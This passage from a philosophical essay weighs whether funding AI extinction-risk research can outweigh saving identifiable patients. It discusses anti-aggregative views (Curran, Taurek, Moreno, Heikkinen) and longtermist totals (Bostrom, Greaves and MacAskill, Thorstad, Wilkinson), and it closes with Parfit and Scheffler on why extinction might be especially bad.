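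A skeptic's best argument is probably about what people may do to one another. A dying man may choose a risky operation for himself, but it doesn't follow that he may impose one on everyone else. Developers who launch a dangerous system expose people to a risk that most of them never accepted, whereas developers who wait fail to provide a cure. This resembles Foot's contrast between killing someone for his organs and not giving someone a drug. The argument supports waiting without relying on a count of the people the launch endangers.

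The contrast isn't perfect, because a government that bans AI development also stops people from building something that might save them. And airlines expose people on the ground to a tiny risk of death without asking each of them, so a skeptic who makes this argument has to say how much risk is too much. But a 10% chance of killing everyone is clearly too much to impose on people without their consent, even if the skeptic can't say exactly where the limit is.

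This still doesn't give the dying patient much of an answer. Developers might reduce what he loses by waiting if they used narrower AI systems to look for treatments while delaying the dangerous ones. Bostrom doubts that this would save many lives quickly, since new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

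## May a small chance of mass death outweigh certain deaths now?

Few donors could lower the risk of extinction by a whole percentage point. Arthur, the philanthropist choosing between operations for ten patients and AI security research, could halve a one-in-a-million risk to 100 million people. Funding the research would save 50 lives in expectation, while funding the operations would save ten. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that someone who compares claims one at a time must fund the operations, whether they judge ex ante or ex post.

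Her argument applies to followers of Taurek, and also to people who would save five strangers rather than one but would stop the train for the unconscious man no matter how many passengers that delayed.

### What each person stands to gain

Ex ante, each patient has about the strongest claim possible, because he will certainly die without the operation and almost certainly live with it. The research would improve each citizen's chance of survival by five in ten million, so a patient's claim is about two million times as strong as a citizen's. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but no individual has a claim to that total. If the country had 8 billion people, the research would save 4,000 lives in expectation, but each citizen's claim would be no stronger. Arthur would still have to pay for the operation even if there were only one patient.

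Curran supports this with an example in which Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. Nobody else can help, and Harry would run a very small risk of being hit by a car if he crossed. Most people think he has to cross. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death is too small to count against someone else's near-certain death. She thinks that even theories that allow claims of similar strength to be added together must favor the patients, because the citizens' claims are too weak to include.

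But if 100 million people had to cross roads like Harry's to save one child, each with a five in ten million risk of dying, about 50 of them would die. It is much less obvious that they should all cross. The ex ante view can't explain this difference, since each person would run the same small risk as Harry.

### Fifty deaths that may never happen

The ex post view seems more promising for AI research because it includes the claim of whoever ends up dying, even if nobody can name that person yet. In an earlier version of her paper, Curran explains the method with five doses of a medicine. Bernard is already ill and needs all five. Five healthy people need one dose each as a vaccine, and exactly one of them will fall fatally ill without it. Ex ante, Bernard's claim is five times as strong as any of theirs. Ex post, the claim of the one who would fall ill is as strong as Bernard's. If there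 were only a 60% chance that one of the five would fall ill, Curran would discount that person's claim by 40%.

In Arthur's case, the 50 deaths expected without the research are an average, since the catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. So there aren't 50 particular people whose claims can be weighed against those of the ten patients. Curran instead gives each citizen a claim against death and discounts it by 99.99995%, the chance that the donation makes no difference. She hardly discounts the patients' claims, so Arthur should again pay for the operations.

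She thinks this also affects what he could say to the patients. If he chose the research, he couldn't tell them that other people would have died if he had saved them, because he would be almost certain that nobody else would have died.

The answer changes if each citizen faces a separate risk. Suppose the danger comes from faulty AI medical devices, and each device can kill only its own user.

| | One catastrophe for everyone | A separate risk for each person |
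|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk without the research | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Each person's risk with the research | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Expected lives saved | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the research saves nobody | 99.99995% | practically zero |
| Chance that it saves more than ten people | 0.00005% | over 99.999999% |

If the risks are separate, about 100 people will die if Arthur does nothing about the devices, and the research will save about half of them. Curran accepts that the ex post view then favors the research. A strict follower of Taurek would see a tie, since each of the 50 would lose as much as each of the ten, and the number of people on each side wouldn't matter.

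The ex ante view treats the two columns alike, because each citizen gains the same small chance in both. This is hard to defend when the risks are separate, since Arthur would let about 50 people die to save ten. Curran gives a simpler example in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Exactly one person in a million will die of a disease, and a pill that causes nausea would prevent it. If each person thinks the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, the pill is in nobody's interest ex ante, but somebody will certainly die without it.

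### Large threats and small differences

Curran argues that the strength of a claim depends mainly on how much the money reduces the risk, not on how large the risk was to begin with. Arthur's research could therefore still lose if the threat were more likely. This matters for AI because some people who work on it, including Hubinger, think extinction is far more likely than one in a million. The table applies Curran's argument to a country of 100 million people.

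| Risk before | Risk after | Each person's gain | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 50 |
| 10% | 9.99995% | 1 in 2 million | 50 |
| 10% | 9% | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 60% | 10% | 1 in 2 | 50 million |

The threats in the first two rows are very different, but the claims are equally strong. Cutting a 10% risk to 9% would be an extraordinary achievement, but a patient's claim would still be about 100 times as strong as anyone's claim to the cut. Even in the last row, each citizen's claim is only half as strong as a patient's, so someone who always satisfies the strongest claim would save one patient rather than make the cut in that row.

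Reductions as large as those in the last two rows are rare. Even Shulman and Thornley's whole package of precautions might lower the risk of catastrophe by as little as 0.1 percentage points, and one donor would account for only a tiny share of that reduction.

The far future is harder still to influence. Curran assumes for the sake of argument that people who will live thousands of years from now have the same claims as people alive today. Their claims are still very weak, because hardly anything donors do now is likely to help them. She mentions money left in trust as a possible exception, and allows that future people may deserve some extra priority if they are likely to be very badly off.

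### Looking for the strongest claim

Moreno's view is closer to Taurek's, and she at first seems to reach the opposite conclusion. She thinks a skeptic should look for the person with the strongest claim, wherever and whenever that person lives. Most people who will ever live probably haven't been born yet, so the person who could gain the most from help is probably one of them, and so is the person with the worst life. If that were all that mattered, a skeptic would have to focus on the far future.

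But help for people in the far future would probably never reach them. Moreno compares cutting one person's risk of death by one in 100,000 with saving another person for certain from paralysis of the legs. Death is worse, but she thinks the second person should come first. For the same reason, someone likely to die of malaria this year can have a stronger claim to help than someone in the far future who will suffer more.

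She also compares a ship with a disease. The ship has 1,000 people aboard, and a rescuer can reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance that it sinks and drowns them all. The disease threatens 1,000 people independently, and a medicine would reduce each person's risk of death by the same amount. Each action saves one life in expectation, but the first has a 0.1% chance of saving anyone, while the second has a 63% chance of saving at least one person.

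So numbers can matter indirectly, even to someone who doesn't add up claims. If 5,000 people took the medicine instead of 1,000, the chance of saving at least one of them would rise to over 99%. If 5 million people took it, it would save about 5,000 lives, but the chance of saving at least one could barely rise further, so a skeptic who cares only about that chance would have hardly any more reason to provide it.

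Moreno thinks extinction is like the ship, because it would affect everyone in the future together. She tentatively concludes that a skeptic should focus on the near to medium term, perhaps the next few centuries, because some of the strongest claims will belong to people living then, and people today have a reasonable chance of helping them. She would also support work to prevent extinction if it had good enough odds of success.

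Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies similar reasoning to charities, including the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides mosquito nets. It starts from Scanlon's example of Jones, a technician getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup final for ten minutes, but he should be rescued even if millions are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment compares with his pain. The paper then treats small chances of avoiding death like the viewers' small losses. On this view, nobody alive or yet to be born has a strong claim to a tiny cut in extinction risk, so a donor should help the world's poorest people, whom she can help a lot and with high confidence.

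But a mosquito net only lowers a child's risk of dying, say by one in 500. A million nets would then save about 2,000 children, but each child's claim would be only 1/500 as strong as that of a patient who will certainly die without an expensive operation. Rethink Priorities judges claims ex ante, so on its view it is hard to see why the nets should come before the operation, even if the operation costs as much as all the nets. It does propose to consider how much a dollar achieves, but that would favor the nets only if the children's small claims could be added up.

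The ex post view makes a stronger case than the ex ante argument for funding nets rather than extinction research. Children mostly catch malaria separately, so the charity can be almost certain that a million nets will save many lives. This also explains why saving a single hospital patient needn't take priority over the nets.

### Should the probabilities count?

Rasmussen took up this question in *Should the Probabilities Count?*, a title that echoes Taurek's. A follower of Taurek might doubt that probabilities should count, because Taurek asks what each person would lose. A citizen who dies in an AI catastrophe loses her whole life rather than a fraction of it, however unlikely the catastrophe was.

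Still, even a skeptic has to care about probabilities when only one person is in danger, as Alex is in Barnett's two-button example.

It is harder to say how to weigh one person's chance of survival against another's. Suppose a rescuer can either save Alan for certain or try to save Bob with a 1% chance of success. To give them equal chances of survival, she would need a lottery that sends her to Bob 100 times out of 101. Each man would then have about a 1% chance of living, and both would die 98% of the time. If Arthur held a lottery to improve everyone's chances equally, he would have only about a one in two million chance of paying for the operations.

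She could toss a fair coin instead, which would give Alan a 50% chance of survival and Bob a 0.5% chance, but then their chances would no longer be equal. And even if trying to save Bob had only a one-in-a-billion chance of success, she would let Alan die half the time.

Taurek concedes that people should accept a loss much smaller than someone else's, which suggests a better answer. If a one-in-two-million risk counts as a small loss, a citizen ought to let the patients have their operations, just as Harry ought to cross the road. Arthur would then have no reason to insist on her behalf.

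A skeptic who refused to discount for probability would also have trouble with ordinary activities that carry small risks. In another of Curran's examples, a new flight path would save many passengers a lot of time, but it would cross an island where one person lives, and there is a very small chance that a plane would crash on him. If his claim counted as a claim against certain death, it would be stronger than any passenger's, and the flights would have to stop. Curran thinks this would make the view unworkable, and she is surely right. But if skeptics may discount the islander's claim, they must also discount the claims of people who might die in an AI catastrophe.

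### The volcano and the patient

The most damaging reply is that the same reasoning would forbid ordinary disaster prevention. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government could fund an expensive engineering project that would protect them completely, or spend the same money saving Donald, a dying patient in another city. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but it would lower each resident's risk of death by only one in 2,000. Donald therefore has the stronger claim both ex ante and ex post.

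Hardly anyone thinks a government should leave the city unprotected. But if it always put the strongest claim first, it would never strengthen a dam while any hospital had a patient whose life the money could save. Curran admits this is a serious problem and suggests two ways to avoid it.

One option is to judge whole programs of work, not each project separately. A single project will probably save nobody, but a country faces many floods, earthquakes and eruptions. If it protected 10,000 cities that each had a separate 0.05% risk, there would be a 99% chance that at least one disaster happened and the program saved people. Ex post, those people would have claims almost as strong as Donald's.

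She also suggests considering why the probability is low. An evacuation plan or an earthquake-resistant building may be very likely to work if the disaster comes. The uncertainty is mostly about when it will come, so the chance of saving someone grows over time. When people try to shape the far future, they don't know whether their efforts will work at all, and she thinks waiting longer doesn't improve the odds.

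Neither suggestion justifies every sensible precaution. If a program had a 70% chance of saving people, Curran would have to discount their claims by 30%, and a patient who would certainly die would still come first. Judging whole programs also allows useless projects to be approved alongside useful ones. If a government added a cheap, inaudible siren to a good flood program, the program would still almost certainly save lives.

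The time argument also requires long periods when disasters are rare. If the volcano had a 0.05% chance of erupting each year, the chance of an eruption would be about 5% within a century and 39% within a thousand years. Nobody would tell the city to wait that long for its people's claims to become strong enough.

### Many small efforts against one catastrophe

AI research could also be part of a larger program. Arthur's donation alone would probably make no difference, but thousands of donors and researchers together might. Curran doubts that this helps, because each effort against a catastrophe changes the odds so little that a program would need an impractical number of them to be nearly certain of saving anyone.

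That depends on each project's chance of success. If every project had an independent one-in-two-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, it would take about 1.4 million projects to have an even chance that at least one succeeded. If each had a 1% chance, 69 would be enough. Nobody has good evidence about which figure is closer for AI safety research, so Curran's doubt is reasonable but far from proven.

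Adding more projects also can't guarantee that work to prevent human extinction will save anyone, because extinction can happen only once. Floods keep happening in different places, so a large enough flood program will eventually save someone. But if there is a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone, even a perfect program can reduce the risk by only ten percentage points, because there is a 90% chance that there would be no catastrophe to prevent.

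An ex post skeptic therefore discounts every claim in favor of this program by 90%. The skeptic would put a single dying patient before the program, even though it is certain to remove a 10% risk of death for all 8 billion people alive. Someone who adds up lives would compare 800 million expected deaths with one. But even someone who doesn't add them up can find this result unbelievable, because a 10% risk of death is serious for anybody, and the program would remove it for the patient's family and everyone else he knows.

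### Does it matter whether others die with you?

Critics can also attack the contrast between the AI catastrophe and the faulty devices. Both kill 100 people in expectation, and the research would halve both risks. In her earlier version, Curran considers a principle that the philosopher Bastian Steuwer calls "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss", which implies that Arthur should treat the two cases the same way.

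Curran rejects the principle. She thinks expected deaths are a useful guide only when they show what is likely to happen, because that determines what Arthur can say to the people he doesn't help. In the devices case, he can tell the patients that about 50 others would have died, but in the catastrophe case he can say only that there was a tiny chance that many others would have died.

This difference is real, but it would be odd for it to weaken a citizen's claim. In both cases the research lowers her risk from one in a million to one in two million. Dying is no better for her if all her neighbors die too. She could reasonably ask Arthur why he would protect her from a faulty device but not from a catastrophe that is just as likely to kill her.

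Skeptics who ask "worse for whom?" should find her question especially awkward, because the cases differ in how deaths are spread across the population, and no single citizen experiences that. Lang and Lawlor made a similar complaint about Taurek's coin, whose fairness is visible only when one compares several people. An ex ante skeptic can consistently tell the citizen that she has only a weak claim in either case, but about 50 people then die from the devices.

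If Curran is right, funders who are skeptical of aggregation should prioritize preventing scattered accidents that will almost certainly kill some people over preventing a rare catastrophe, even when both would kill the same number on average. That would favor work on AI failures in hospitals and cars over work on extinction, because the deaths from those failures are separate and predictable, not because they would come sooner.

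### Which belief should go?

Curran's argument shows a conflict between longtermism and moral theories that don't add up claims. She doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism, and says the argument can equally well count against those theories. She still thinks a plausible theory must require saving the man on the track and at least permit work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

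One could distinguish a small harm from a small chance of a great harm. However badly things go, a late passenger loses only some time, while a citizen in Arthur's country could lose her life. Someone could therefore refuse to add up the passengers' delays but still add up the citizens' risks. This distinction explains why the volcano matters more than a train delay, and it seems better than distinguishing separate deaths from shared ones. But adding up risks is still aggregation, and anyone who accepts it will have to let the ten patients die if the risks add up to more.

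Arthur's country might also avoid the conflict if its citizens paid for the research. Curran discusses reasons to help other people and leaves open what people may do for their own safety. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, halving a one-in-a-million risk is worth $5 to each citizen, or $500 million for the whole country. If the research costs less than that, the citizens could buy it for their own protection, and Arthur could pay for the operations. The conflict would return if the government took the money from the hospital's budget.

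## If numbers count, do the vast totals follow?

Someone willing to add up lives can tell Arthur to fund the research, because 50 expected lives are more than ten. But arguments for putting extinction first usually rely on much bigger totals, because those totals include future people, who could outnumber the living by a million to one.

### Where the totals come from

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that if each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But he thought a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. Extinction would waste everything the galaxies offer, and because they last for billions of years, a delay would waste only a tiny part of it. By his estimate,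 cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Ten years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a more modest figure that leaves out space travel. He assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for 100 years, that makes

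1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives

He then says that lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. One percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, so the sum is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

Bostrom's multiplication is right for his smaller figure but wrong for his much larger one of 10⁵² lives, most of them lived by minds running on computers. He says that even if the larger figure has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives, or a hundred billion times a billion. His inputs give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. The error doesn't change his conclusion because both totals are so large.

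Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use an average instead. If civilization has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁵. They argue that in a wide range of decisions, such as how a philanthropist should spend $10,000 to improve the world, the best options are nearly always among those with the best expected effects on the very distant future. They also argue that people ought to choose from those options. On their figures, the expected future is about 100,000 times as long as the next century. An action that helps the distant future therefore does more good overall even if it does only slightly more than 1/100,000 as much good per year as the best short-term action.

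### What the argument adds to saving five

Saving five strangers rather than one requires much less than this. In the drug case all six people exist, each will die without the drug, the drug works, and the owner loses nothing by giving it away. Getting from there to 10¹⁶ lives takes at least four more premises:

1. Never being born counts as a loss, just as dying does.
2. Each additional life adds as much value as the one before it.
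3. A tiny probability of a huge benefit is worth the full product of the two.
4. People must choose the option with the best expected outcome.

Bostrom openly makes the first two assumptions, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one and that a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists. He says he is keeping to the simplest case and doesn't try to settle the philosophical disagreement.

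The argument also assumes that future happiness counts as much as present happiness. If happiness counted for 1% less with each year into the future, everything after the first century would make up only about 37% of the total, even if humanity lasted forever. But Greaves and MacAskill know of no moral philosopher who would defend discounting happiness just because it comes later, and most critics object to other parts of the argument.

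### People who are never born

Cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would prevent 80 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. The 100 million lives in Bostrom's figure are additional expected births rather than prevented deaths, because those people would never be born if humanity died out.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A person who never exists isn't there to be worse off, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Someone can ask Taurek's question, "worse for whom?", about people who might never exist and still save five people rather than one in the drug case, since each death there is worse for the person who dies.

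Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He compared this loss to poverty, hunger and disease, and thought it would make extinction a very important concern but not one that overrides all the others. He added that if people alive now had even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, their own stakes could be enormous. But they would then have reason both to hurry and to be careful, a conflict his later surgery comparison explores.

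The person-affecting view has trouble with choices that affect who is born. Any policy with large effects changes when people meet and have children, so within a few centuries it leads to an entirely different population. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The later people have lives worth living and would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so the choice wasn't worse for any of them. Yet hardly anyone thinks the choice was acceptable.

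Wilkinson (2023) turns this into a proof in *How to neglect the long term*. In the simplified version below, Ann is alive now and the others might live in the future. A 1 means a great life and a 0 means a life that is just okay.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use up the resources | 1 | 0 | 0 | never born | never born |
| Conserve them | 0 | never born | never born | 1 | 1 |
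| Imaginary comparison | 1 | 1 | 0 | never born | never born |

The imaginary outcome has two great lives and one okay life, just like conserving. If it makes no difference who gets which life, the two outcomes are equally good. The imaginary outcome is better than using up the resources, because it is better for Ben and worse for nobody. So conserving the resources is also better than using them up.

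Hirose used the same steps to show that saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan. Anyone convinced by Hirose has to explain why the reasoning stops working when some of the people haven't been born. The natural answer is that Dev and Eve can't be swapped for Ben and Cara, because they are different possible people and nobody has to create any of them. Wilkinson offers another proof that avoids the swap, but it assumes that two outcomes with equally many people are always either equally good or one is better than the other. This assumption is incompatible with Chang's idea of parity.

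Both proofs compare only futures that contain people, and show that improving those people's lives can be better than improving lives now. To cover larger populations, Wilkinson adds the premise that one more person with an excellent life doesn't make an outcome worse, but both sides of the comparison still include future people. If everyone died tomorrow, there would be none. Someone could therefore accept that we should leave later generations a good world if they are going to exist, without thinking it a loss if they never do. On that view, the cut of 10⁻⁸ would still save only 80 people.

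### Does each additional life add as much?

Other critics agree that a happy new person makes the world better, but deny that a trillion of them add a trillion times as much value. Average utilitarians, for example, judge a world by how well off people are on average, so adding a huge number of people can matter less than improving the lives of existing people.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that such theories often end up agreeing with theories that do add up lives. This is because the average includes a background population that our choices don't affect, such as people in the past, animals and perhaps aliens. If this population has N members with an average welfare of c, then adding n people with welfare w raises the average by

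n(w − c) / (N + n)

As long as n is much smaller than N, doubling the number of new people almost doubles the gain. The table uses one of their examples, with 10 billion existing people whose welfare is 1. The figure of 10¹⁵ background people, also with a welfare of 1, is invented.

| Option | Rise in the average if nobody else exists | Rise in the average with 10¹⁵ others |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the 10 billion people from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.00001 |
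| Add a trillion people with welfare 1.5 | 0.495 | 0.0005 |

An average utilitarian would help the existing people if there were no background, but with the background she thinks adding the new people is about 50 times better. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other theories. For instance, some theories that value equality come to behave like theories that add up welfare and give extra weight to the badly off.

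But the agreement holds only while the background is larger than the population in question. In the table's example, even an infinite number of new people could not raise the average by more than 0.5, so a 10⁻⁸ chance of creating them would be worth as much as raising five million existing people from 1 to 2. That is still a lot, but ordinary charity could match it. If the background were a thousand times larger, the equivalent would be five billion existing people. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is much larger than the present human population, which makes extinction matter more to an average utilitarian but doesn't justify Bostrom's 10⁵².

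It is also strange that the value of preventing an AI catastrophe should depend on how happy insects and aliens are. If their average welfare were 2, adding people with a welfare of 1.5 would make the world worse. Wilkinson repeats an old objection that what happened in ancient Egypt can't matter to a choice that affects only the future. He points out that if we ignore unaffected lives and treat people impartially, we need to assume very little else to reach a theory that adds up lives. So the second premise is easier to defend than the first. The background argument doesn't help against person-affecting views, because the theories that Tarsney and Thomas study depend only on how many people have each level of welfare, not on who they are.

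### Giving up a little probability at a time

Wilkinson thinks that avoiding the vast totals by rejecting tiny probabilities has a serious drawback, which he calls timidity. Suppose one policy is certain to give future people great lives. Another has a 99.9% chance of giving the same people vastly better lives, and otherwise leaves them with okay ones. The second seems better. Suppose the trade is then repeated, each time giving up 0.1 percentage points of probability for another vast improvement. After 999 trades, the chance of success is only 1 in 1,000, but every trade looked worth making. Anyone who prefers the original certainty to this last gamble must either refuse one of the trades, however large the improvement, or accept that a series of improvements can leave things worse.

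He also looks at the gamble from each person's point of view. If the best possible life is good enough, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it gives every future person higher expected well-being than a guaranteed great life. It would be odd to call a gamble worse overall when it is better for everyone who takes it. This argument doesn't depend on adding up lives, so it should also trouble people who compare claims ex ante.

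Many people would still take the guaranteed great life, and they don't seem unreasonable. Lives would also have to become astonishingly good for either argument to work, and nobody knows whether they can. Wilkinson aims only to show that some possible future would be worth such a gamble. Whether humanity's real future is good enough, and whether anyone can improve its chances, are factual questions. He concludes that critics of longtermism would do better to dispute those facts than to reject it on moral principle alone.

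### How long is the future?

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for a billion years. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what happens if the danger continues. In his simplest model, every century has the same risk r of extinction, and the expected number of further centuries is

(1 − r) / r

At a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity survives about four more centuries on average. With 10 billion people in each, that is 4 × 10¹⁰ lives, or 1/250,000 of Bostrom's total. Thorstad chose 20% because people who want to prioritize existential risk often quote similar figures. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, for example, participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%.

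In this model, people who survive one century face the same risk in the next, so removing all of this century's risk would add one century's worth of lives. If Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in risk applied only to this century, it would add about 500 lives, compared with the 100 million he calculated.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) explains much of the difference. Bostrom's reduction applies to cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any point in the next billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). If the risk is 20% now, people would have to make this century and all later ones about 100,000 times safer. So a reduction that looks tiny may be far more than anyone could achieve.

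Other dangers matter for the same reason. Thorstad reworked a study of a $250 billion program to reduce biological risks. In the study's most favorable model, the program cost at most $5 per year of life saved. The cost rose to between $50 and $200 once he added a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, and to between $250 and $1,000 when he also assumed that the program would reduce risk only in the present century. The same problem applies to work on AI, because people who survive AI could still destroy themselves with a virus.

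For people alive today, halving a 20% risk of extinction saves ten times as many lives as halving a 2% risk. In Thorstad's model, however, the two reductions are worth the same once future lives are included, because the future is shorter when the risk is higher. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have a stronger argument from the deaths of living people than from the size of the future.

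Their best reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, the risk could fall and stay low. The table shows how many lives the cut of 10⁻⁸ would then add, using Thorstad's formula with a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

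| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 1 in a million per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 10 centuries | 1,800 | 13 million |
| 50 centuries | 500 | 2,300 |

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives holds only if the danger ends soon and the risk then becomes extremely small. Thorstad thinks this is probably false, but longtermists don't have to be confident that it's true. If there is a 1% chance that the top right-hand cell is correct, the cut in risk still adds a million lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill reason this way when they get 10¹⁵ people from a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years.

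That is a good reply for anyone who accepts the third premise. It means nearly all of the total comes from a few optimistic guesses about the distant future, and nobody can say whether the right probability for them is 1% or one in a million. The larger estimates are far less secure than the word "conservative" suggests, though Thorstad hasn't shown that the future is short.

### From better to required

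Someone could accept everything so far and still deny that anyone has to act on it. People generally think they are allowed to do less good than they could, and that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better result. Greaves and MacAskill answer that neither belief holds when enough is at stake. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, calls this the Stakes Principle, a name borrowed from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. It seems right in some cases, such as lying, which is normally wrong but which a person should do if a murderer will otherwise kill ten people. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, argue more simply that longtermist work is a duty because it does a great deal of good with little personal sacrifice.

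Heikkinen replies that the Stakes Principle gets its appeal from cases in which each person on the winning side also has a strong claim. The murderer's victims would lose their lives, while the murderer would only be denied the truth. Suppose instead that someone could prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe by letting one person die. People who would stop the train for the man on the track can agree that enough broken fingernails add up to an enormous harm, and still say that the rescuer must save the one person. So they can accept that the longtermist option has the better outcome without accepting a duty to choose it.

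Extinction may be a similar case. Heikkinen thinks that coming into existence, even if it is a benefit, is plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. Preventing extinction would then give a moderate benefit to a vast number of people, while fighting poverty gives a larger benefit to fewer people. The very small chance of preventing extinction further weakens the future people's claims, as in Curran's argument about Arthur.

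Greaves and MacAskill answer that tiny benefits to each person can create duties. One vote hardly changes anyone's prospects, and neither does one more soldier in a world war, but some people still have a duty to vote or to fight. Heikkinen agrees that small benefits can matter when nobody has a much stronger competing claim. But a voter who passed a drowning man on her way to the polls would have to stop and help him.

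Heikkinen admits that one identified patient can't outweigh an unlimited number of statistical victims. So the strongest individual claim can only be one consideration among several, and a large enough total could outweigh it. Heikkinen therefore assumes that the longtermist option is better, but not overwhelmingly so. Longtermists say it is overwhelmingly better, so the objection is weakest against those who believe the largest totals.

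It also applies more clearly to the unborn than to the living. Someone killed by AI loses far more than a fingernail, and more than a moderate benefit. A funder who rejects the Stakes Principle can leave out Bostrom's 100 million possible people, but she still has to decide how much to spend on the 80 who are already alive.

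## Can extinction be especially bad if totals do not count?

If possible future people don't count, extinction may seem no worse than any other way for 8 billion people to die. Parfit gives his best-known argument that it would be much worse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the step from peace to the 99% war was the greater loss, but he thought the step from 99% to 100% was far greater.

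With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill 80 million more than the first. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild. Parfit thought the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If those billion years were a single day, civilization so far would have lasted less than a second.

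Someone who counts a missing birth as equal to a death can agree with Parfit without assuming that humanity would last a billion years. If the population soon recovers, the second step becomes the greater loss once the survivors have more than about 7.84 billion descendants, which could happen within a century or so of recovery. But it becomes *far* greater only if humanity then lasts a long time. If the 80 million survivors never grew in number and their line died out after four centuries, they would have only about 320 million descendants, and the first step would be by far the greater loss.

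Parfit also had a reason for thinking extinction especially bad that doesn't depend on adding up happy lives. He thought it would be terrible for anyone who cares about science, art and moral progress, because humanity's greatest achievements may still be to come. This reason depends on a long future, but not on how many people live in it.

Extinction may be special even apart from these achievements. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them.

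### What the living would lose

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examines extinction using Scanlon's contractualism. She considers four reasons it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end civilization and rational life, cause pain and early death, and traumatize people who knew it was coming. She accepts only the last two. She rejects the first because people who never exist can't object, and the second because the end of civilization is not in itself a loss to any particular person.

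On her view, an AI that killed everyone would terribly wrong each of the 8 billion people alive. But Parfit's second step would add only the deaths of the last 80 million and whatever dread people felt about humanity ending. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity could die out without anybody being wronged. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls views like this "equivalence" views, on which extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. Torres distinguishes them from "further-loss" views, on which the end of humanity is an additional loss.

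Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that not existing can't harm anyone. If they are right, possible people might have claims to exist. A numbers skeptic would then have to compare those claims with those of living people, but she wouldn't think that a trillion such claims are stronger than one.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) suggests a further loss to the living. In one of its scenarios, you live a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. In another, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more babies are born. Scheffler thinks most people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see no point in starting work she couldn't finish in her lifetime. Many projects depend on successors to continue or benefit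 from them, even if the people working on them rarely think about it.

This gives each living person a reason to want humanity to continue. A researcher, for example, has that reason no matter how many other people share it, and she needs some successors but not trillions.

The problem remains even if the catastrophe is sudden and nobody has to live through those bleak years. The researcher wants people to cure the disease, not just to die believing that they will. If nobody is left to finish her work, it fails even if she never finds out.

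Still, a failed project is usually a smaller loss than an early death, so Scheffler's argument would not give the researcher a stronger claim than a dying patient. It also has little bearing on the distant future. Scheffler mentions the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. This is funny because almost nobody's projects depend on what happens billions of years from now.

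### Valuing humanity itself

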